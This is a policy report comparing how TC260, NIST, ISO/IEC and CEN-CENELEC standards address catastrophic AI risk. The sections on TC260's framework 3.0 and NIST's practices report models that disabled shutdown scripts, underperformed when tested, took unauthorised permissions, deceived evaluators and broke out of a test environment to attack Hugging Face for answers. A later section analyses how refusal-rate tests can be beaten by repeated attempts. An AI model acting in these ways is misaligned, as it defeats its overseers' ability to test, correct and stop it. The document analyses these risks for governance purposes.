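# Are technical standards bodies competent to handle catastrophic AI risk? TC260, NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC compared

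## How do technical standards bind AI developers, and what would competence over catastrophic risk require?

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised organisation or committee (a standards body), that sets requirements, test methods or guidance for a product or process. Most standards exist to make products compatible and cheaper to build, and companies follow them because customers and suppliers do. Governments also use them to fill in the details of laws. For example, a legislature may require a certain kind of AI system to be robust and leave a standards body to work out what a developer has to do and how an inspector would check it. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this, which are that standard-setters have expertise that lawmakers lack and can update a text more easily than a parliament can amend a statute. It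 adds that politicians may be glad to see sensitive questions settled out of public view.

AI makes this division of labour harder to maintain. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, might help someone build a weapon or might escape their developers' control. Some people argue that standards can only codify mature practice, which would make them the wrong tool for dangers nobody yet knows how to measure well. Others reply that rules on such dangers cannot be enforced until somebody specifies in technical detail what compliance means.

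### Process standards and performance thresholds

A process standard lists the steps an organisation must take without specifying a result. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how to manage AI inside an organisation. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) says the standard requires an organisation to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data properly and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can verify all of this, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

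A performance threshold is a measurable result that a system must reach or must not exceed. China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains several, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes them as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose numerical safety requirements. One applies to training data, and according to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a dataset fails if more than 5% of it is illegal, "unhealthy" or contrary to core socialist values. Someone must still decide which texts count as unhealthy.

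The difference between a process standard and a threshold is large for weapons risks. A process standard can require a developer to investigate whether its model would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, but only a threshold would define how much help is too much.

### Four bodies that write AI standards

TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) dates from April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database*. It sits under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the state market regulator, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, steers it. The industry ministry is also involved, according to SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs the committee and addressed its March 2026 meeting, whose agenda SESEC published.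 SAC approves every national committee of this type. Under the general rules in the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for applicants, *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, a committee needs at least 25 members, drawn from producers, users, consumers and public-interest representatives, each with at least five years in the field. In about 2016 TC260 had 81 members, most of them officials or people from domestic technology companies, according to The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*. Its working groups have a broader membership. The AI security group launched in spring 2026 has 89 member organisations, and SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* lists the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens among them.

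Companies and research institutes draft TC260's texts, working groups discuss them, the committee invites comments, and the state adopts and publishes the result. For the generative AI standard this took almost two years. A drafting group started in June 2023 and reported to a TC260 working group that August and September, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard*, and the final version dates from April 2025. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the system "enterprise-led" and state-guided, contrary to the common European assumption that Beijing simply dictates. Zhu's own example suggests that state guidance extends to which harms a standard covers. An earlier version of the generative AI standard sorted risks into five groups, from violating socialist values to infringing other people's rights, and the drafters took them directly from a regulation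 that the CAC and six other state departments had issued.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the United States Department of Commerce, and its AI work follows presidential executive orders as well as legislation. NIST consults companies and other outsiders when it prepares a text, but it is not a consensus committee and issues the text without a ballot of member organisations. It published its main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024; both are voluntary.

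ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge counted 51 full participants and 26 observers in November 2025, with the United States, China and Russia all represented. The parent committee chose an American, Wael William Diab, as the first chair. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) still lists him as chair, with Canadian, Irish, Japanese and Chinese delegates among the heads of working groups. National bodies vote on whether to open a project and later on successive drafts, and the committee works through the comments submitted with the votes. Governments do not have to adopt the resulting standards.

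CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that EU law recognises, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is their largest technical committee, with more than 1,000 experts. The experts apply through their national standards bodies and come from industry, universities and civil society, although some civil society groups allege that large technology companies have captured the work. JTC 21 writes ordinary voluntary standards and also harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to support an EU law. The Commission describes its own role as limited. It says it sends officials to meetings as observers and counsellors, leaves the drafting to the experts, and reviews the finished text before giving it legal effect.

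### From voluntary text to binding rule

A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law by doing so. There are four main ways in which that can change.

The plainest way for a standard to bind developers is for the law to make it compulsory. China divides its national standards into mandatory ones, marked GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. The current version of its Standardization Law took effect in January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Under that law, everyone concerned must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. A regulator can start the process, as the CAC did when it proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents. Lawmakers elsewhere can make an existing voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into a statute.

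A regulator can also make market access depend on a standard that is formally voluntary. Chinese rules on generative AI require a provider to undergo a security assessment, as part of a filing with the authorities, before it opens a service to the public. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that also surveys the law, reports that the provider must also satisfy GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks the standard as a recommendation, but a company can't launch its service without meeting it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, calls national standards generally non-mandatory and a good reference point for compliance, which is accurate except where a permit depends on meeting one.

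European law gives AI providers a legal advantage for following certain standards. The Commission first sends the standards organisations a request. Its request for the AI Act, finalised in May 2023, covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and concerns high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and the Commission checks them against the Act and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may show compliance by other means, but it must then make the case itself. International standards do not carry this presumption automatically. The Commission found that the aims and definitions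 of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new text. For general-purpose models the EU has a code of practice, drafted outside the standards bodies, which carries no such presumption.

The remaining way standards can bind developers is through the courts, without a regulator. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States because of how judges decide negligence cases. A person who suffers harm can sue a company that breached its duty of care, and courts look at the industry's customs and standards to judge what care was due. But a company can follow custom and still be negligent if the custom itself is unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs went without one, but a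 radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost for want of it.

Kierans and colleagues apply this to NIST's 2024 profile, which suggests that developers plan how to stop work on a generative AI system, or withdraw it, if the risks prove unacceptable. In 2023, leading companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House that named NIST's framework as a place to develop shared standards, and several had warned publicly about catastrophic risk. A court could therefore treat the profile as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, and a company without such a plan would be exposed to liability even if none of its competitors had one.

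The argument is a sound account of how courts reason about negligence, but "legal force" is a strong term for what the standard supplies, which is evidence that a judge or jury may weigh lightly. NIST invites organisations to apply the framework "as best suits their needs", and Kierans and colleagues concede that neither document gives frontier developers a clear template for governance and reporting. Their case also rests on a shipping dispute rather than a judgment against an AI company. They acknowledge that tort law acts after the event and cannot prevent every harm. This is a severe limit for a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed what the defendant can pay, a problem they describe in the nuclear industry.

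### Catastrophic risk and five tests of competence

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm from the misuse of an AI system or from loss of control over it. The form of misuse that policymakers discuss most is CBRN uplift, which is help from an AI model that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain or use. Uplift is measured against what people could do without the model, so a model provides little if it only repeats information found in any library, but may provide a great deal if it guides a novice through a step where novices usually fail. Loss of control covers cases where a system pursues its own goals and its developers cannot stop it.

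EU law has a related category, "systemic risk", which applies to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Kierans and colleagues point out that this category differs in kind from the Act's "high-risk" category, which depends on what people use a system for, such as recruitment. A frontier model may be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its maker intended, and the danger can arise during development, before there is a product on the market to certify.

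That makes the task unlike ordinary product standardisation, and a body fit to take it on would have to pass five tests.

- Expertise: the body needs people who understand weapons science and the control of AI systems as well as how to evaluate a model, because others could not tell a dangerous capability from a harmless one.
- Speed: it has to write and revise its texts about as fast as the models change, because a test designed for one generation of models may miss what the next can do. The ICC, which favours standards, accepts that standard-setting is often slow by comparison with AI.
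- Access to sensitive information: it needs to see developers' unpublished test results and, for some weapons, classified knowledge, because limits drawn up without them would be guesses and a fully public test could serve as a guide for attackers.
- Authority to decide how much risk is acceptable: it needs a mandate from the public or from a government answerable for the choice, because the people who would bear the risk mostly have no seat on the committee. Hennessy and Mügge raise the same difficulty about discrimination by algorithms, where they regard the amount of bias a society should tolerate as an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.
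- Legal force: some law, regulator or court has to stand behind the text, because a developer under competitive pressure can otherwise drop an expensive precaution when a rival does.

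## What has TC260 written about catastrophic risk, and what does it require?

Since February 2024, TC260 has written about the risks of AI helping people build weapons and of humans losing control of AI, mostly in voluntary guidance. Its enforceable texts deal with illegal content, personal data and the security of particular products. Before a company can open a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must show that the chatbot refuses politically forbidden questions, but the standard it has to meet contains no equivalent test for questions about making a pathogen.

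### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Most of TC260's guidance on catastrophic risk is in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It published Version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and has reissued the framework every September since. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy of the English text, presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described a possible future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. Concordia AI, a consultancy, called this a substantial treatment of frontier risks in its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

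Version 2.0, in September 2025, went further on both subjects. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 was concerned that terrorists could get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer. Among other remedies, it proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. On its own this would do little about retrieval, because a model trained without this material can still look up a dangerous document and explain it.

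To address loss of control, TC260 proposed that humans make the final decision at critical stages, and that operators have circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations. To enforce either idea, a regulator would first have to define a critical stage or an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But the new version covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer leave open how the Communist Party ranks them. They note that China has made its binding AI rules so far mainly to control political content, and they don't expect that to change.

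TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a state news agency notice, the CAC guided the work and its data and technology centre took part in the drafting. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes signs that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, with each gain in ability helping to produce the next. The drafters ask whether the technology's speed and direction could go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and conclude that this needs attention and vigilance. They also call for research into "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that they don't consider the existing guidance sufficient.

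The new version is more concrete about how models misbehave. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested. In another case, models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the developer, but the description fits the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *AI失控，反噬开始* (贺, 2026) recounts that models under internal testing at OpenAI inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold answers to their test, and attacked it to get them.

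None of the framework's three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to stay influential without issuing new binding law. Companies that expect their regulator to consult the framework have a reason to read it carefully, but a regulator could penalise a company over weapons uplift only if the company had broken a separate, binding rule.

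TC260's intended audience is also somewhat uncertain. The official English translations and the reference to the Global AI Governance Initiative suggest that the frameworks are mainly diplomatic, in which case the passages on weapons are weak evidence of what Chinese developers will have to do. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 was written mostly for Chinese ministries, developers and standards bodies. Their reasons are that TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week, and that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The second reason is stronger, although those standards cover subjects such as the labelling of AI-generated content and do not yet cover weapons.

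### What the generative AI standard left out

TC260 once addressed catastrophic risk in its basic security requirements for generative AI services, which providers used to prepare for a regulator's assessment. It published the requirements in February 2024 as a committee technical document, one step below a national standard. Providers were to pay attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and be cautious about systems that might deceive humans or replicate or modify themselves. They were also to watch for people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

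The draft national standard that TC260 issued for comment in May 2024 did not contain this passage. The final text, GB/T 45654-2025, also covers only current harms, such as illegal content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

TC260 does not appear to have publicly explained the omission. One likely reason is that the passage was untestable. An inspector can count how many questions a chatbot refuses, but can't easily establish whether a company has paid enough attention to self-replication. Another may be that the standard came from a regulation mainly about content and individual rights. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework took up the subject four months after the draft. The timing is consistent with a decision to put speculative risks in guidance and testable ones in the standard, but doesn't prove it.

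Deleting the passage removed little protection, because the passage had no threshold or test attached. But the document a provider must satisfy before launch no longer mentioned weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

### What a 95% refusal rate means

The February 2024 document also introduced the testing method that the national standard follows. A provider prepares three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 and covers all the listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more. The third has at least 500 harmless questions, some of them on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more. Without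 this last test, a provider could pass by building a model that refused everything.

The questions a model should refuse cover two groups of risks: violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. The first group includes promoting terrorism, but a request for help growing a pathogen might not promote anything and could read like an ordinary question from a biology student.

If TC260 used the same rule for weapons, with a sample of 300 questions and a required refusal rate of 95%, a model could answer 15 of them and still pass. A regulator may tolerate this for political content, because one forbidden answer among many refusals does limited damage. For weapons, the risk depends on how often a determined person would get through. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.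 In 50 attempts it is about 92%.

A stricter pass mark would help, but a sample of 300 is too small to support a very strict one. A model that answers 1% of forbidden questions has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in a sample (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that the true failure rate was well below 1%. At a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

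Assuming that attempts are independent is unrealistic, and it can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again for the same reason, so 14 attempts may give an attacker little more chance than one. The provider may also notice the attempts and close the account. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and rephrase the request, and a wording that defeats the safeguards once may also work for many other questions. Failures may also cluster by subject. The overall refusal rate would be the same whether the 15 failures were spread across the whole sample or all concerned one kind of pathogen on which the model's safeguards don't work at all.

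A count of refusals is also a poor measure of uplift, because it gives every answer the same weight. One model could fail for giving many harmless answers, while another could pass despite giving one answer that solves the hardest step in making a weapon.

TC260 identifies two further weaknesses in version 3.0. The first is that users of an open-source model may remove or weaken its safeguards, and the developer cannot then repair every copy. A refusal rate measured before release is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave after someone has altered it. This is a serious limitation in China, where leading developers publish many of their models. The second weakness is that models may hide their capabilities when they recognise a test.

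In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing, including tests of models' guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an arrangement in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would make it harder for a company to assess itself too favourably, but it would not supply a test for weapons uplift where the underlying standard has none.

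### WG9 and the first mandatory AI projects

Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, the AI security group that TC260 launched in spring 2026. He also directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute whose safety work includes testing whether models help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so the head of TC260's AI work comes from an institution that knows the subject. Many of WG9's 89 member organisations are there for other reasons, since the group also handles ordinary product security. Membership by itself does not give them access to classified weapons knowledge or to a competitor's unpublished test results.

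At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new projects, five standards under development and two translations, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Two of the projects are for mandatory standards.

One of these concerns human-like services, such as companion chatbots. It sets basic and enhanced requirements for data security, content safety and risk management. Its drafters have argued about users who come to depend on a chatbot, children, and how people can delete what a chatbot remembers about them. The harms at issue can be severe for the person affected, but they are a different problem from mass casualties.

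The other project comes closer to addressing loss of control. It covers agents, which are AI applications that operate other software to carry out tasks for a user. China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, leads the drafting. The draft includes rules on an agent's identity, the permissions and tools it may use, and the records operators must keep. It also requires human intervention in high-risk operations and a way to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency.

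According to SESEC, some participants objected to making this standard mandatory, arguing that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature and premature binding rules could hold back innovation. The objection about the definition is serious, because a company has to know whether a mandatory standard applies to its product. Immaturity is a weaker reason to reject the whole text. Keeping logs and limiting permissions are established practices in computer security, and agents that can already spend a user's money or delete files need them.

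An emergency shutdown is harder to specify. Stopping an agent that has made a mistake is straightforward, but TC260's own framework describes models that disabled the script meant to stop them. A standard for loss of control would have to state how to test the shutdown against a model that tries to avoid it. The project's scope is also limited to applications that run on devices or in the cloud to meet users' needs. A standard for agent applications might not have covered the models in the Hugging Face incident, which were under internal testing.

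None of the projects that SESEC described in April 2026 sets a requirement on CBRN uplift. The shutdown and human-intervention rules for agents come closest to a requirement on loss of control, but they address it as a product security issue. TC260's research on agents has a similar emphasis. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page report in which the committee identified 11 threats and measures against them. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although the proposed measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system.

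Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a separate standard for classifying AI risks and grading their severity. This standard might one day connect the frameworks' warnings to actual duties. The framework classifies and grades risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic, and noted that TC260 wants the regulators of individual industries to adapt it.

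The factors only partly fit catastrophic risk. Two of them depend on how people use a system, so a chatbot with a hundred million users would tend to rank above a specialised biology model with a few hundred. Yet the biology model could well pose the greater risk of helping someone develop a weapon, since a single user may be enough. Only the intelligence factor reflects what a model can do, and general intelligence is a rough guide to whether a model can help with a particular weapon. A grade would also have no effect until a regulator attached obligations to it.

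### How quickly warnings become requirements

TC260 writes guidance faster than it writes standards. Version 3.0 of the framework, which includes the passage on models breaking into outside systems, appeared about two months after the Hugging Face incident. The generative AI standard took almost two years. SESEC reports that WG9's leaders expected the standard on human-like services to be approved in April 2027, which would be 16 months after the CAC published the draft of the regulation it supports and a year after the final version. Part of the delay arose because the drafters had to revise their text to match the regulation.

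Drafters can issue a warning once they agree that a danger exists, but to write a requirement they must also agree on who has to do what, how an inspector will check it and what happens to products already on sale. Companies have more reason to object to a requirement, as the debate over agents shows.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its frameworks into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with NIST's. Some evidence supports this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by that October standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. AI Safety in China (2025) also noted that technical standards plans from early 2025 mentioned frontier risks. But the government already knew what it wanted developers to do about labelling. TC260 first warned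 about weapons in February 2024, and more than two years later WG9's reported projects still contained no corresponding requirement. Slow drafting can't fully explain this, since no standard on the subject seems to have been under way.

That may be changing. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports including one by Bloomberg, described plans for a wide set of safety standards, partly to address the risk of AI escaping human control. The reports gave no date for the standards, and TC260's role is still unclear.

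## How do NIST, ISO/IEC and the European committee compare with TC260?

NIST has done more technical work on catastrophic risk than TC260 or the other two committees, but none of it binds developers. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee, has barely begun on the subject. JTC 21, the European committee, writes standards for other kinds of harm, because EU lawmakers assigned the gravest risks from general-purpose models to a separate code of practice. None of the four appears to have said publicly how much help with a weapon is unacceptable.

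### NIST and its AI center

NIST's fullest guidance on weapons is still a draft. In July 2024 NIST published the first version of AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines on dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm. In the second version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, protect the model from theft and release it only once the risk is under control. The appendices apply this advice to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

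Under the draft, each developer decides what level of risk is unacceptable. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, listed five changes in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and put risk thresholds first. NIST closed the comment period in March 2025. The project was still active that August, according to a note Werner later added to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

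At NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do as well as how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group, and the tests can take place in classified environments. CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported, so it now has agreements with five leading developers.

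TC260 has no known equivalent to CAISI's agreements. But the agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements, and they don't appear to let CAISI block a release because of what it finds.

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI to develop DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions concern realistic tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, such as synthesising a protein. About 30 frontier models took the test. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

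A test like TC260's, which counts refusals, is poorly suited to such questions, since a model that refused them all would be useless to honest chemists. DualChem doesn't measure uplift directly, which would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and its published results have no pass mark. Scale has withheld the questions so that models can't learn the answers in training. A committee that circulates its drafts to hundreds of members would find it difficult to do the same.

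NIST acknowledges that this kind of measurement is immature. It has written that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In November 2026, NIST released a draft specifically on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which was open for comment until 22 February 2027.

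NIST has moved faster on loss of control. In October 2026, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and TC260's planned standard for agent applications might not cover training or evaluation.

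The three agencies advise developers to restrict any channel through which someone or something could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, and to test their controls before relying on them. This advice addresses the problem of a model that resists shutdown more directly than TC260's draft does, although it doesn't specify what a control must achieve. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so each developer has to decide how serious an incident is. A broader revision of NIST's incident guidelines is also still to come, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

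The US government has tried to set a capability threshold for hacking, but it gave the job to the NSA rather than NIST. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director sets a classified standard for models' cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The government then asks for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developer first releases them to selected partners. Participation is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By late August, a senior official had said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

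Secrecy keeps the test away from attackers and from developers who might train their models to pass it, but it also means that few people can find mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official writes the standard and applies it, and proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. NIST would have the smaller role of publishing the criteria for choosing the partners who get early access.

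CAISI is also small and politically exposed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could make it soften its findings, while others think it might bring more money and influence. CAISI still issues guidance, but it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, so outsiders can't judge how well it uses its unusual access.

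### How state laws refer to standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically addresses catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evades its developer's control, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

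This wording names no standard and does not require developers to follow one. But developers must comply with their own frameworks or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes a NIST practice into its framework can therefore be penalized for not following it, while a more cautious company can describe its approach in general terms. SB 53 also allows California's emergency services office to accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the document is at least as strict. The October practices include notifying the government, but it is unclear whether they would qualify, because they are voluntary.

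New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers reworked to resemble California's law, takes a similar approach. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a stronger incentive to follow standards than California's law does, but the NIST profile only lists CBRN information as a risk to manage and sets no limit on it.

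### ISO/IEC SC 42 and China's part in it

The international committee's two main texts on risk do not require a frontier developer to look for any particular danger. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the organisation must consider how its AI systems affect individuals and society. A company could in principle be certified against 42001 without ever testing for weapons uplift, if its own assessment had not identified uplift as a significant risk. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. It is only guidance, so a company can't be certified against it.

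SC 42 has done some work related to loss of control. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, it agreed in April 2021 to hold a member vote on a project about the controllability of automated AI systems. The project became a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024. The specification covers how an operator can observe a system's state and take back control, but it concerns automated systems in general rather than models that deceive their operators. Another project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A shared method would make results from different countries easier to compare, but governments would still have to decide which results to accept.

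The committee also has a new preliminary work item on AI safety. At this stage, experts explore a subject before members vote on whether to open a project. An earlier item on data life cycles reached a ballot in six months, and one on ethical and societal concerns seems to have taken a year. Drafting takes longer. SC 42 formed an advisory group on management systems in October 2019, approved the project for 42001 a year later and published the standard in December 2023. At that pace, a standard on AI safety would not appear before about 2030.

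Chinese officials have led the SC 42 working group on computational approaches, whose projects include a reference architecture for knowledge engineering. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the state market regulator claims that China has led work on 78 standards, with 29 on common subjects such as data governance and security and 49 on applications such as smart cities. The regulator also said that China and several other countries had developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it called the first international standards proposal on governing the technology.

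Xinhua does not name the committee handling the proposal. The risks it mentions, deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models (usually by corrupting the data they learn from), resemble the content and security problems in TC260's enforceable texts. There is no sign that China has proposed an international standard based on the passages about weapons and self-replication in TC260's frameworks.

### JTC 21 and the delayed AI Act

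The European Commission requested standards in May 2023, and JTC 21 missed the August 2025 deadline. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also agreed that a standard could skip the final vote if the public enquiry, an earlier stage at which national members and others comment, had a positive result. Skipping the vote saves time, but JTC 21 would then publish the standard first and deal with objections in the next version.

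The European Commission expected the first standards to appear in 2026. It will review them after that, so most providers are unlikely to have a presumption of conformity before 2027.

The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk uses of AI, mainly because the standards were not ready. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

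The standards would have covered little of the catastrophic risk even if they had been completed on time. If an employer screens applicants with a tool built on a frontier model, the standards can govern how the tool handles data and how staff oversee it, but they don't cover the information the same model could give someone about growing a pathogen.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act deals with that danger through its rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in consultation with companies, academics and civil society. They missed their legal deadline by about two months, but worked much faster than JTC 21. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

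The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN weapons, a developer has to consider whether its model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. For loss of control, it has to consider whether people could become unable to direct, modify or shut down the model, including through deception or self-replication.

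For each risk, the signatory tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. It must define risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. In most cases it must use independent outside evaluators, and it must report its findings to the Commission's AI Office.

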